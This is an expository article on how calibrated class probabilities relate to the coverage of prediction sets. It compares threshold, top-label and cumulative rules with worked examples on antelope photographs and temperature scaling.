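# Calibrated class probabilities and the coverage of prediction sets

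## How do class probabilities become a set of labels, and when is the set valid?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of K possible labels. Most classifiers first compute a probability vector, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for each label and sums to 1. Common practice is to report only the label with the largest number. A prediction set is a list of labels, based on more of the vector, that should contain the true label at a stated rate. Ideally, the list is short for clear inputs and longer for doubtful ones. The stated rate is called the nominal level and written 1−α, so α = 0.1 means the sets should contain the true label for 90% of inputs. Many methods for building these sets rely on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, to reach the nominal level.

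### Why a set instead of one label

Some inputs do not contain enough information to determine the label. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a photograph of an antelope that could be an impala, a gazelle or a hartebeest, and a botanist who could name a plant in the field but has only a blurred phone picture of its flower. From the picture, the botanist can usually only narrow the answer to a few species. A classifier that must name exactly one label for such pictures will often be wrong, however well it was trained. Always listing the five most probable labels is a crude remedy, since five is too many for a clear picture and may be too few for a blurred one.

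Prediction sets also suit cautious decision makers. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) compares two kinds of user. One maximises the average benefit and needs the class probabilities. The other wants a benefit that holds with probability 1−α, and for this user a suitably chosen prediction set is enough. Suppose a doctor has a set of three possible diseases and picks the treatment whose worst result across the three is the least bad. If the set contains the true disease with probability 90%, the treatment does at least that well with probability 90%. This argument relies only on the set's coverage, so if the real coverage is 80%, the doctor's 90% guarantee is false.

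A set's size also matters, and how much depends on who reads the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme readers of sets made by conformal prediction, which picks a set's threshold using held-out labelled data. An expert verifier finds the true label whenever the set contains it. A random guesser picks a label at random, so when the set contains the true label, the guesser is right half the time if the set has two labels and a tenth of the time if it has ten.

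### Two rules

The fixed-threshold rule includes every label whose predicted probability is at least t, where t is the same for all inputs. The cumulative rule adds labels from most to least probable until their predicted probabilities sum to at least 1−α.

Suppose a classifier gives the antelope photograph probabilities of 0.6 for impala, 0.3 for gazelle and 0.1 for hartebeest. With t = 0.25, the fixed-threshold rule returns impala and gazelle. With t = 0.05 it returns all three labels, and with t = 0.7 it returns none. At the 90% level, the cumulative rule starts with impala, at 0.6, then adds gazelle, which brings the total to 0.9, and stops. At the 50% level it stops after impala, and at the 95% level it includes all three.

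The cumulative rule includes the nominal level, but a threshold of t = 0.25 doesn't by itself specify how often the sets will contain the true label. The t that gives 90% coverage has to be found, either from the predicted probabilities or by counting how often the sets contain the true label on labelled data.

### The oracle

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) starts from an imaginary oracle that knows the true probability of each label given the input, $\pi_1(x), \dots, \pi_K(x)$. The oracle applies the cumulative rule to these probabilities, and the resulting set contains the true label with probability at least 1−α for every input. No smaller fixed set does so, because taking the largest probabilities first reaches a given total with the fewest labels. If the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), impala and gazelle together cover 90%,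 while no single label covers more than 60%.

A set can't include part of a label, so the sum of its probabilities usually exceeds the target. At the 50% level, for example, the oracle has to include impala, which alone covers 60%. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues, 2025) defines success for the cumulative rule as coverage of at least 1−α, because even the true probabilities would fail a test that required exactly 1−α.

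Random inclusion of the last label removes the overshoot. The oracle of Romano and colleagues leaves that label out with probability

$$\frac{\text{sum of the included probabilities} - (1-\alpha)}{\text{probability of the last label}}.$$

At the 50% level, the oracle drops impala with probability (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6 = 1/6, leaving the set empty, so coverage is exactly 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. At the 80% level, it drops gazelle with probability (0.9 − 0.8)/0.3 = 1/3, and coverage is 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.8. Randomising makes coverage exact, but at the 80% level it also returns an empty set one time in five, even for a photograph that is certainly an impala.

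### Coverage of every input, or coverage on average

The oracle achieves conditional coverage in its strictest form:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

where C(x) is the prediction set for input x and Y is the true label. Marginal coverage asks only for the average over all inputs, $P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$. There are versions in between, which ask for coverage within a group of people, within a class of true labels, or among sets of a given size. Coverage of every input implies marginal coverage. The reverse fails, and a small example shows by how much.

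Suppose half of all photographs are murky, with true class probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the other half are clear, with probabilities (1, 0, 0), where the first class is impala. The nominal level is 80%. The cumulative rule without randomisation returns two labels for a murky photograph and one for a clear one, so it covers 90% of the murky photographs and all of the clear ones. The fixed-threshold rule with t = 0.5 returns only impala every time. It covers 60% of the murky photographs and all of the clear ones, which averages to exactly 80%, so its sets are marginally valid. They are also smaller, with one label each against an average of 1.5 for the cumulative rule. But the fixed-threshold rule is a poor choice for anyone who cares about the murky photographs in particular, because its coverage of them is 20 percentage points below the nominal level.

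The two rules solve different problems. Chzhen and colleagues show that, with the true probabilities, the cumulative rule gives the smallest sets under a limit on the error for each input, while a fixed threshold gives the smallest sets under a limit on the average error only. The result for the fixed threshold assumes that the probabilities vary continuously across inputs.

Coverage for each input is also hard to check. A photograph normally comes with one true label, which its set either contains or does not, and one outcome is not enough to estimate a rate. In their experiments, Chzhen and colleagues use error rates per class instead. Similarly, *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives its decision rules for sets whose coverage holds for every input, then applies them to sets whose coverage holds only on average.

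### Realized and anticipated coverage

Real classifiers are not oracles. Their vectors are estimates, $\hat p(x)$, and Romano and colleagues warn that putting estimates into the oracle's procedure gives sets with no statistical guarantee. To see what can go wrong it helps to separate two quantities, which Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, define formally. For n inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

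$$\text{realized coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \in C(x_i)\,],$$

$$\text{anticipated coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k \in C(x_i)} \hat p_k(x_i).$$

Realized coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label. Anticipated coverage is what that share would be, on average, if the predicted probabilities were true. Computing it takes no true labels, only the vectors and the sets. (If the rule includes a label at random, its probability of inclusion takes the place of a plain yes or no in both sums.)

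The coverage gap is realized coverage minus anticipated coverage. For example, a classifier might give each of 1,000 photographs a probability of 0.6 for impala, 0.3 for gazelle and 0.1 for hartebeest, when 500 are actually impalas, 300 gazelles and 200 hartebeests. The cumulative rule at 90% returns impala and gazelle every time, so anticipated coverage is 90%, realized coverage is 80%, and the gap is minus 10 percentage points. If the counts had been 700, 200 and 100 instead, realized coverage would have been 90%, as anticipated, even though the probabilities of both included labels were off by 10 percentage points.

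The cumulative rule is constructed to keep anticipated coverage at or above the nominal level for every input, whatever the classifier. Actual coverage can therefore fall below the nominal level only if it is lower than anticipated coverage.

### Three kinds of calibration

Full calibration compares the whole vector with what happens. For every vector q that the classifier outputs and every label k,

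$$P(Y = k \mid \hat p(X) = q) = q_k.$$

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, illustrate calibration of the full set of class probabilities with iris flowers. Among flowers given probabilities of 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica, the three species should occur 70%, 10% and 20% of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists multiclass, joint, canonical and strong calibration as other names for this property.

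Class-wise calibration takes one label at a time. For every label k and every probability p,

$$P(Y = k \mid \hat p_k(X) = p) = p.$$

Collect all photographs to which the classifier gives gazelle 0.3, however it divides the other 0.7. Thirty percent of them should show gazelles.

Confidence calibration concerns only the top label:

$$P\big(Y = \arg\max_k \hat p_k(X) \,\big|\, \max_k \hat p_k(X) = p\big) = p.$$

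Among all photographs whose top label has probability 0.6, whether that label is impala or hartebeest, the top label should be right for 60%.

Full calibration implies both of the others. The converse is false, and *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) has a three-label example in which class-wise and confidence calibration both hold while full calibration fails. Between the two weaker kinds the relation is less tidy than textbooks suggest. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, ranks class-wise calibration above confidence calibration, and as a rough guide to difficulty that is reasonable. But Silva Filho and colleagues construct forty cases, in four groups of ten, that are class-wise calibrated and not confidence calibrated:

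| Predicted vector | True labels among the ten cases |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

Label 1 has probability 0.4 in the second and third rows, and it is the true label in 3 + 5 = 8 of those twenty cases, or 40%. The observed frequency also matches the probability for every other label and probability. The top probability is 0.4 in the first two rows, but the top label is correct in only 4 + 3 = 7 of those twenty cases, or 35%. The class-wise check for label 1 combines cases where label 1 is the top label with cases where it ranks second, and the errors in the two groups cancel.

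### Measuring calibration and adjusting it

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which tests confidence calibration. It sorts N inputs into bins $B_1, \dots, B_b$ by the probability of the top label, then averages the distance between accuracy and mean top probability across the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{b} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_j) - \text{mean top probability}(B_j)\big|.$$

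The forty cases fall into two bins of twenty. In one bin, the mean top probability is 0.4 and accuracy is 0.35; in the other, both are 0.6. The ECE is therefore ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0 = 0.025. Simeone points out that this result depends on the number and width of the bins, which are arbitrary. A more basic limitation for prediction sets is that the ECE uses only the top probability, while a set of two or more labels also depends on lower ones.

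Temperature scaling is the standard quick repair. A neural network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label before it converts the scores into probabilities. The method, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced for this purpose, divides all the scores by one positive number T, the temperature:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A value of T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a value below 1 sharpens them. Developers choose the T that maximizes the probability of the true labels in held-out data. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

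The prediction sets can change a great deal. With T = 2, the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.47, 0.33, 0.19), and the cumulative rule at 90% returns all three antelopes. With T = 0.25, it becomes roughly (0.94, 0.06, 0.001), and the rule returns only impala. The set can have one, two or three labels depending on T, but the best guess stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

### Calibrated and uninformative

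A classifier can be fully calibrated even if it ignores its inputs. Simeone gives the example of a predictor that always outputs the overall frequencies of the labels. If 60% of the photographs in a collection show impalas, 30% gazelles and 10% hartebeests, this predictor outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every photograph. It is fully calibrated because all the photographs receive this same vector, and the labels occur among them with exactly those frequencies.

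At the 90% level, the cumulative rule turns this predictor into a set of impala and gazelle for every photograph. Realized coverage over the collection is also 90%, but the sets miss every hartebeest, and a photograph in which the animal is unmistakable gets the same two labels as a blurred one. With 1,000 equally common labels, each label has probability 0.001, so each set needs 900 labels to reach 90%. A classifier that identified every input correctly and with certainty would also be fully calibrated, but its sets would hold one label each.

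Valid marginal coverage thus requires far less than the oracle's knowledge of each input. Chzhen and colleagues want to limit the error for each input, and they write that a model used with the cumulative rule must output calibrated probabilities. But calibration can mean any of three properties, coverage can be marginal or conditional, and in the example of the 700 impalas the sets had the expected coverage without calibration in any of the three senses. This leaves open what must be true of predicted probabilities for sets built from them to have the stated coverage.

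## Which kind of calibration does a prediction set need?

The kind of calibration a prediction set needs depends on the rule that builds the set, because the coverage gap reflects only the errors on labels in the sets, and different rules pick different labels.

### The coverage gap, label by label

A set contains the true label if some label k is both in the set and true. Each input has only one true label, so the probabilities of these events add up:

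$$P(Y \in C(X)) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} E\big[\mathbf{1}[k \in C(X)]\;\mathbf{1}[Y = k]\big],$$

where E is the average over inputs and their labels. Anticipated coverage is the same sum with the predicted probability $\hat p_k(X)$ in place of $\mathbf{1}[Y = k]$. Subtracting it gives

$$\text{coverage gap} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} E\big[\mathbf{1}[k \in C(X)]\,\big(\mathbf{1}[Y = k] - \hat p_k(X)\big)\big].$$

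Noarov and colleagues build their coverage guarantees on this split. They call each term of the first sum the coverage of label k, and they distinguish it from coverage among the inputs whose true label is k. In the earlier collection of 500 impalas, 300 gazelles and 200 hartebeests, every set consists of impala and gazelle. Impala contributes 50 percentage points to realized coverage, but coverage among the impala photographs is 100%.

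Impalas were 10 points rarer than the predicted 60%, which accounts for the whole gap of −0.1. Gazelle contributes nothing to the gap. Hartebeests were 10 points more common than predicted, but the sum leaves out that error because no set includes hartebeest.

With 700 impalas, 200 gazelles and 100 hartebeests, the errors of +0.1 for impala and −0.1 for gazelle cancel only for people who use the whole set. Someone who keeps only the first label of each set expects 60% coverage and gets 70%. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) describes the same kind of cancellation for labels that form a tree, such as disease groups divided into severity levels. It splits the total error into one part for each branching point, and an error of +0.1 at the top can cancel an error of −0.1 further down.

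### Full calibration works for every rule based on the vector

If a rule computes the set from the probability vector alone, all inputs with the same vector q get the same set. Under full calibration, each label k occurs among these inputs with frequency $q_k$, so every term of the sum is zero for this group. This is true for every vector, so the total gap is also zero.

The argument doesn't depend on how the rule chooses its labels. It works for a fixed threshold, for the cumulative rule, and even for a rule that lists the three least probable labels. Realized and anticipated coverage agree not just marginally but also among inputs with the same vector, and therefore among sets of the same size. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* gives a general version of this result. If a classifier is fully calibrated, so is any prediction derived from its vector, including the prediction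 that the set contains the true label.

The argument fails if the rule uses something besides the vector. The earlier predictor, for example, outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every photograph and is fully calibrated over the whole collection. If a rule returns only hartebeest for photographs from one reserve, the anticipated coverage there is 10%, but the realized coverage is zero if that reserve has no hartebeests.

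Most rules for building prediction sets don't need full calibration, and with many labels, checking it takes an impractical amount of data. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a weaker requirement called decision calibration, which only requires predictions to be right for a chosen group of decision makers. If the group includes every possible decision maker, it is the same as full calibration. Someone who builds sets by one known rule is a single decision maker, so they may need much less than full calibration.

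### The fixed-threshold rule

Class-wise calibration is enough for the fixed-threshold rule, because the rule includes or excludes each label based on that label's probability alone. For example, all inputs for which the model gives gazelle a probability of 0.3 have gazelle in their sets when t = 0.25, and none do when t = 0.35. Under class-wise calibration, 30% of these inputs show gazelles, so the errors in their gazelle probabilities average to zero in either case. The same is true for every other probability and label.

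This makes realized coverage equal to anticipated coverage, but neither has to equal t or 1 − t. The threshold applies to each label separately, so a label enters a set only if it is true in at least a share t of the cases where it has that probability. Coverage depends on the total probability of the included labels. With t = 0.25, the rule anticipates 90% coverage for a photograph with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and 60% for one with (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). To aim for 90% on average, a developer can adjust t until average anticipated coverage reaches 90%, but realized coverage may still miss 90% if the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

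For a particular threshold, a condition somewhat weaker than class-wise calibration is enough. Suppose half of all photographs get a gazelle probability of 0.3 and half get 0.5, but gazelles make up 40% of each half. Both probabilities are off by 10 points, in opposite directions. With t = 0.2, every set includes gazelle and the two errors cancel. With t = 0.4, only the sets for the second half include it, so gazelle contributes −0.05 to the gap.

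In *Panprediction*, Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025) use step calibration, a condition that suits thresholds. They define it for yes-or-no outcomes, requiring that for every value v, the errors average to zero over all inputs whose predicted probability is at most v. Applied to each label separately, this covers the fixed-threshold rule, because if the errors sum to zero over all inputs and over those with predicted probability below t, they also sum to zero over the rest, which are the inputs whose sets include the label.

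Exact step calibration implies ordinary calibration, because the error at any single probability is the difference between two of these sums. When calibration is only approximate, the two kinds of error can differ greatly in size. Suppose a label has fifty equally common probabilities between 0.2 and 0.7, and its errors alternate between +10 and −10 points from each probability to the next. Its average absolute calibration error is 10 points, but the errors below any threshold nearly cancel, so the label never contributes more than 0.1/50, or 0.2 points, to the coverage gap.

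*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related condition that limits the error over every interval of predicted probabilities. Under this condition, someone who acts as if the probabilities were true suffers, on average, the loss they expected, a guarantee the paper calls "no surprises". Including a label when its probability is at least t is one such action.

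### Sets with a fixed number of labels

Confidence calibration is enough if every set contains only the top label. Anticipated coverage is then the average top probability, realized coverage is the classifier's accuracy, and confidence calibration makes them equal. Confidence calibration also helps with the one-label sets that the cumulative rule produces. At the 90% level, the rule returns a single label exactly when the top probability is at least 0.9, so if the classifier is confidence-calibrated, at least 90% of these one-label sets contain the true label.

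Confidence calibration concerns only the top label's probability, so it doesn't ensure that the probabilities of the other labels are accurate. For example, a classifier that always outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) when the true class frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) is confidence calibrated, because its top label is correct 60% of the time. At the 90% level, the cumulative rule adds labels from most to least probable until their predicted probabilities total at least 0.9. It returns the first two labels, which include the true label only 70% of the time.

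Class-wise calibration doesn't guarantee the coverage of top-label sets. In the forty class-wise calibrated cases of Silva Filho and colleagues, top-label sets have an anticipated coverage of 50% but a realized coverage of 47.5%. The top-label rule depends on how the labels rank, unlike the fixed-threshold rule.

Even with confidence calibration, coverage is only right on average over the predicted labels. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives the example of a patient whose predicted disease is D, with confidence 0.6. The patient wants to know how often people with this same prediction have D, but confidence calibration only ensures that 60% of predictions made with confidence 0.6 are correct across all predicted diseases. Suppose half of these patients are predicted to have D and 40% of them do, while the other half are predicted to have E and 80% of them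 do. The overall rate is 60%, but coverage is only 40% for patients whose one-label set is D. The paper proposes top-label calibration, which requires the confidence to be right for each predicted label separately.

Some systems always list the r most probable labels. *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (2020) calls the matching condition calibration within the top r. It requires that, among inputs whose r largest probabilities sum to s, the true label is one of those r labels in a fraction s of cases. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) notes that full calibration implies this for every r.

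Calibration within the top r isn't enough for the cumulative rule, whose sets vary in size. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and a model gives their top two labels probabilities of 0.91 and 0.03 for the first input, and 0.80 and 0.14 for the second. For each input, the top label is right as often as stated, but the true label is among the top two 100% of the time for the first input and 88% of the time for the second. Calibration within the top two still holds, because both inputs have a top-two sum of 0.94 and the true label is among the top two in 94% of all cases. At the 90% level, the cumulative rule returns one label for the first input, which is correct 91% of the time, and two labels for the second, which include the true label 88% of the time. Overall coverage is 89.5%, while the model's probabilities imply 92.5%.

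### The cumulative rule

The cumulative rule decides whether to include a label using the label's rank and the total probability of the labels above it. A label can therefore have the same predicted probability for two inputs but be included in only one of their prediction sets. Class-wise calibration averages the label's errors over both inputs, but only the error for the input whose set includes the label counts towards the coverage gap.

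The following classifier is class-wise calibrated and confidence calibrated, but its cumulative sets miss the true label too often. It has five labels and two equally common inputs, A and B.

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Label 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, predicted | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, actual | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, predicted | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
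| B, actual | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.3 for both inputs. The label's true frequency is 20% for one input and 40% for the other, which averages to 30%. Label 2 gets a probability of 0.1, and its true frequency averages 10%. The probabilities of the other three labels are correct for each input. These include label 3, which is the top label for both inputs, so the classifier is top-label calibrated and therefore confidence calibrated.

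At the 90% level, the cumulative rule returns labels 1 and 3 for A, because 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. For B it also returns label 2, because 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. Anticipated coverage is 90% for both. Realized coverage is 0.2 + 0.6 = 80% for A and 0.4 + 0 + 0.5 = 90% for B, or 85% overall.

Label 2 causes the whole gap of −5 points. Its errors are +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, but only B's set includes it, so it contributes ½ × (−0.1) = −0.05. Label 1's errors are just as large, but they cancel because both sets include it.

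The fixed-threshold rule does not have this problem with the same classifier. With t = 0.2, it returns labels 1 and 3 for both inputs. Anticipated coverage is 90% for A and 80% for B, while realized coverage is 80% for A and 90% for B, so the two agree on average, at 85%, but not for either input. A developer who wants 90% coverage can't get it by lowering t, because at t = 0.1 label 2 enters both sets at once and coverage jumps to 95%.

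The cumulative rule doesn't fail at every level, either. At 80% it returns labels 1 and 3 for both inputs, and anticipated and realized coverage are both 85%. At 60% it returns label 3 for A and labels 1 and 3 for B. Anticipated coverage is then 70% and realized coverage is 75%, so the gap is positive. Testing the rule at one level is therefore weak evidence about its coverage at another.

*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) gives a more general argument against relying on class-wise calibration. Suppose cat and dog are a classifier's only animal labels, and someone wants the probability that a photograph shows an animal. The natural estimate is the cat probability plus the dog probability. Class-wise calibration calibrates each probability separately, but their sum can be far from calibrated. In the table, if label 1 is cat and label 3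 is dog, the sum is 0.9 for A, where the actual frequency is 0.8, and 0.8 for B, where the actual frequency is 0.9.

The sum is right on average over A and B, so a rule that returned cat and dog for every photograph would have the expected coverage. The sum becomes a problem when a rule uses it to decide whether to add more labels, as the cumulative rule does. That rule stops at cat and dog for A, where the sum is too high, and adds another label for B, where the sum is too low and the added label is never true. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum propose a condition that makes the summed probability nearly calibrated for every fixed group of labels, but the group that the cumulative rule sums over changes from input to input.

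### Unbiased on the labels that get in

The identity suggests a condition that fits the cumulative rule directly. Its terms are all zero if, for every label k that ever enters a set,

$$E\big[\hat p_k(X) \,\big|\, k \in C(X)\big] = P\big(Y = k \,\big|\, k \in C(X)\big).$$

Among all inputs whose prediction set includes gazelle, the average predicted probability of gazelle should equal the share that are gazelles. This is inclusion-conditional unbiasedness. Noarov and colleagues give an algorithm that aims to satisfy this condition when producing class probabilities for set-building rules, and they prove that realized coverage matches anticipated coverage when the condition holds. The classifier in the table violates it at the 90% level. Only one set includes label 2, and the classifier gives label 2 a probability of 0.1 on inputs with that set, although the label never occurs there.

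The condition has only one requirement per label, while full calibration has one for every label at every vector the classifier outputs. But the condition is specific to one rule at one level. The classifier in the table satisfies it at 80%. Probabilities that are unbiased for 90% sets may be biased for 95% sets, so a team that uses both has to check the condition at each level.

This condition is also stronger than marginal coverage requires. In the example of the 700 impalas, both included labels violate it, yet the gap is zero. Kazantsev and colleagues define a weaker criterion, cumulative mass calibration, which requires only that coverage be at least 1−α. This restates the goal and allows the probabilities of individual labels to be wrong. It also allows a negative gap, as long as the gap is no larger in size than the overshoot. A rule with a nominal level of 80% and an anticipated coverage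 of 85% can fall 5 points short of the anticipated coverage and still be valid.

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) presents a framework that includes the coverage gap as a special case. It assigns the user a payoff that depends on the prediction and the true label, and compares the payoff expected from the probabilities with the payoff the user gets. If the payoff is 1 when the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise, the difference is the coverage gap. The paper's measure is stricter than the overall gap because it takes the worst discrepancy over all intervals of expected payoff. Under the cumulative rule, errors in sets with an anticipated coverage of 90% therefore can't cancel errors in sets with 97%. If the rule includes the last label at random, every input has an anticipated coverage of exactly 1−α, and the stricter measure reduces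 to the overall gap. For any one payoff, the error in estimating the measure from n labelled inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, regardless of the number of possible labels.

The table below gives a sufficient condition for each rule. None of them is strictly necessary, because errors on different labels can cancel.

| Rule | What decides whether a label enters | Enough for realized = anticipated coverage | Anticipated coverage |
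|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule based on the vector | The whole vector | Full calibration | Depends on the rule |
| Fixed threshold t | The label's own probability | Class-wise calibration | Average sum of included probabilities; t doesn't determine it |
| Top label only | Whether it ranks first | Confidence calibration | Average top probability |
| Top r labels | Whether it ranks among the first r | Calibration within the top r | Average sum of the r largest probabilities |
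| Cumulative, level 1−α | Its rank and the total probability above it | Inclusion-conditional unbiasedness at that level | At least 1−α |

### How large can the gap be?

A classifier's distance from full calibration limits the coverage gap for every rule based on the vector. Let $r_k(q)$ be the actual frequency of label k among inputs with vector q, and let $d_k = r_k(q) - q_k$ be the error. The actual frequencies and the predicted probabilities each sum to 1, so the errors sum to zero. If the positive errors add up to D, the negative ones add up to −D and the absolute errors to 2D.

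The gap among inputs with vector q is the sum of $d_k$ over the labels in their set. This sum is largest when the set includes every label with a positive error and none with a negative one, and then it equals D. In the opposite case it is −D. So the gap for this vector is at most D in size, which is half the sum of the absolute errors. Averaging over all vectors gives

$$|\text{coverage gap}| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|\,r_k(\hat p(X)) - \hat p_k(X)\,\big|\right].$$

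The sum inside the brackets is the L1 distance between the predicted vector and the actual frequencies. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum call its average the expected calibration error (ECE). Keeping this error small is a much stricter requirement than keeping the usual top-label ECE small.

For the collection with 500 impalas, the absolute errors are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the bound and the actual gap are both 10 points. For inputs A and B, the bound is also 10 points, twice the actual gap. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* gives an example of a classifier that outputs six equally common vectors, which contain the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in every possible order. Two of the three probabilities in each vector are off by 0.1, so the bound is again 10 points. At the 90% level, the cumulative rule always leaves out the label with probability 0.1. The classifier is class-wise calibrated,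 so that label is true 10% of the time. The sets therefore cover exactly 90%, and the actual gap is zero.

The bound is usually loose because it assumes that all the errors in a set have the same sign. Real sets tend to contain some labels that are more common than predicted and others that are less common, and the direction of the error often changes from one input to the next. With many labels, small errors also add up in the L1 distance although they hardly affect any one set. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 labels a probability of 0.001, but half of them never occur and the other half each occur at a rate of 0.002. The bound is 50 points. A 90% set contains 900 labels, so coverage is at worst 80%, when all 100 labels left out are ones that occur. If the rule breaks ties at random, coverage is 90% on average.

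However, no smaller bound would hold for all rules. At the 50% level, the cumulative rule includes 500 of these 1,000 labels, and since their probabilities are equal, tie-breaking alone determines which ones. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically and the labels that never occur come first, the predicted coverage is 50% but the actual coverage is zero.

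## When do wrong probabilities make sets miss the truth, and when do they make them too large?

Under the cumulative rule, overconfident probabilities usually produce small sets that miss the true label too often, and underconfident probabilities produce sets larger than necessary. With a fixed threshold, the same error can raise or lower coverage, depending on the threshold's value.

### One kind of photograph, three sets

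Suppose the true class probabilities for a batch of photographs are 0.6 for impala, 0.3 for gazelle and 0.1 for hartebeest. Three classifiers rank the labels correctly but differ in confidence. One outputs the true probabilities. An overconfident one outputs their fourth powers, rescaled to sum to 1, which is what temperature scaling does at T = 0.25. An underconfident one outputs their rescaled square roots, which corresponds to T = 2. At the 90% level, the cumulative rule gives these sets:

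| Classifier | Predicted probabilities | Set | Anticipated coverage | Realized coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.94, 0.06, 0.00 | Impala | 94% | 60% |
| Correct | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Impala, gazelle | 90% | 90% |
| Underconfident | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | All three | 100% | 100% |

With the overconfident classifier, the rule stops after impala because its probability, 0.94, is more than 0.9. Only 60% of the photographs show impalas, so the coverage gap is −34 percentage points. With the underconfident classifier, the probabilities of the first two labels sum to only 0.81, so the rule adds hartebeest.

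The underconfident classifier has a coverage gap of zero, even though all three of its probabilities are wrong, because its sets contain every label and so have an anticipated and a realized coverage of 100%. That coverage is 10 points above the nominal level, and each set has one label more than it needs.

Including the last label at random lowers coverage in both cases. The overconfident classifier's sets then cover 57%, slightly further below the target, because the rule drops impala 4% of the time. The underconfident classifier's sets cover 95%, which is closer to the target, because the rule drops hartebeest about half the time.

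### Why overconfidence usually means missed labels

The cumulative rule stops adding classes when the running total of their probabilities reaches 1−α, so it stops too early if the totals are too high. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, proved that a temperature above 1 lowers the running total at every rank except the last, where it is always 1, unless all the probabilities are equal.

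The result follows from the definition of temperature scaling, which replaces each probability p with $p^{1/T}$ and rescales. This is the same as multiplying p by $p^{1/T-1}$ and rescaling. When T is above 1, this factor is smaller for larger p. Each of the L most probable labels therefore gets a factor no larger than that of any label below it, so their combined share falls. When T is below 1, the factor is larger for larger p, and the share rises.

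Raising T can therefore only add labels to a cumulative set, without reordering them, so realized coverage can't fall for any input. Lowering T can only remove labels, so coverage can't rise.

In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) tested both overconfidence and underconfidence with an object detector, which finds objects in images and classifies each one. Their detector chose among 80 labels and was slightly overconfident to begin with (its ECE was lowest at T = 1.3). They built cumulative sets at the 99% level while changing the temperature. Coverage gradually fell below 99% as they made the detector more overconfident, and the average set grew towards all 80 labels as they made it more underconfident.

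Real classifiers also make errors that no single temperature describes. A classifier with such errors can be overconfident in its top label and still over-cover, because coverage depends on the total probability of all the labels in the set. Suppose a classifier predicts (0.7, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08) when the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). It overstates the top label's probability by 10 points. But its 90% set contains the first three labels, whose predicted probabilities sum to 0.92 and whose true probabilities sum to 1, so the set over-covers.

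Under the cumulative rule, coverage can exceed the nominal level without any underconfidence, because even the true probabilities usually overshoot it. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, a guide to checking uncertainty estimates, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) interpret coverage below the nominal level as a sign of overconfidence and coverage above it as a sign of underconfidence. For the cumulative rule, the second interpretation can be wrong. Comparing realized coverage with anticipated coverage avoids mistaking the rule's usual overshoot for underconfidence.

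### Coverage changes in jumps

Errors in the probabilities can grow without changing a set until they push a running total across 1−α. The table below shows 90% sets for the same photographs at several temperatures.

| T | Top probability | Sum of top two | Labels in set | Anticipated coverage | Realized coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.901 | 0.997 | 1 | 90.1% | 60% |
| 0.32 | 0.894 | 0.997 | 2 | 99.7% | 90% |
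| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.978 | 2 | 97.8% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 2 | 90.0% | 90% |
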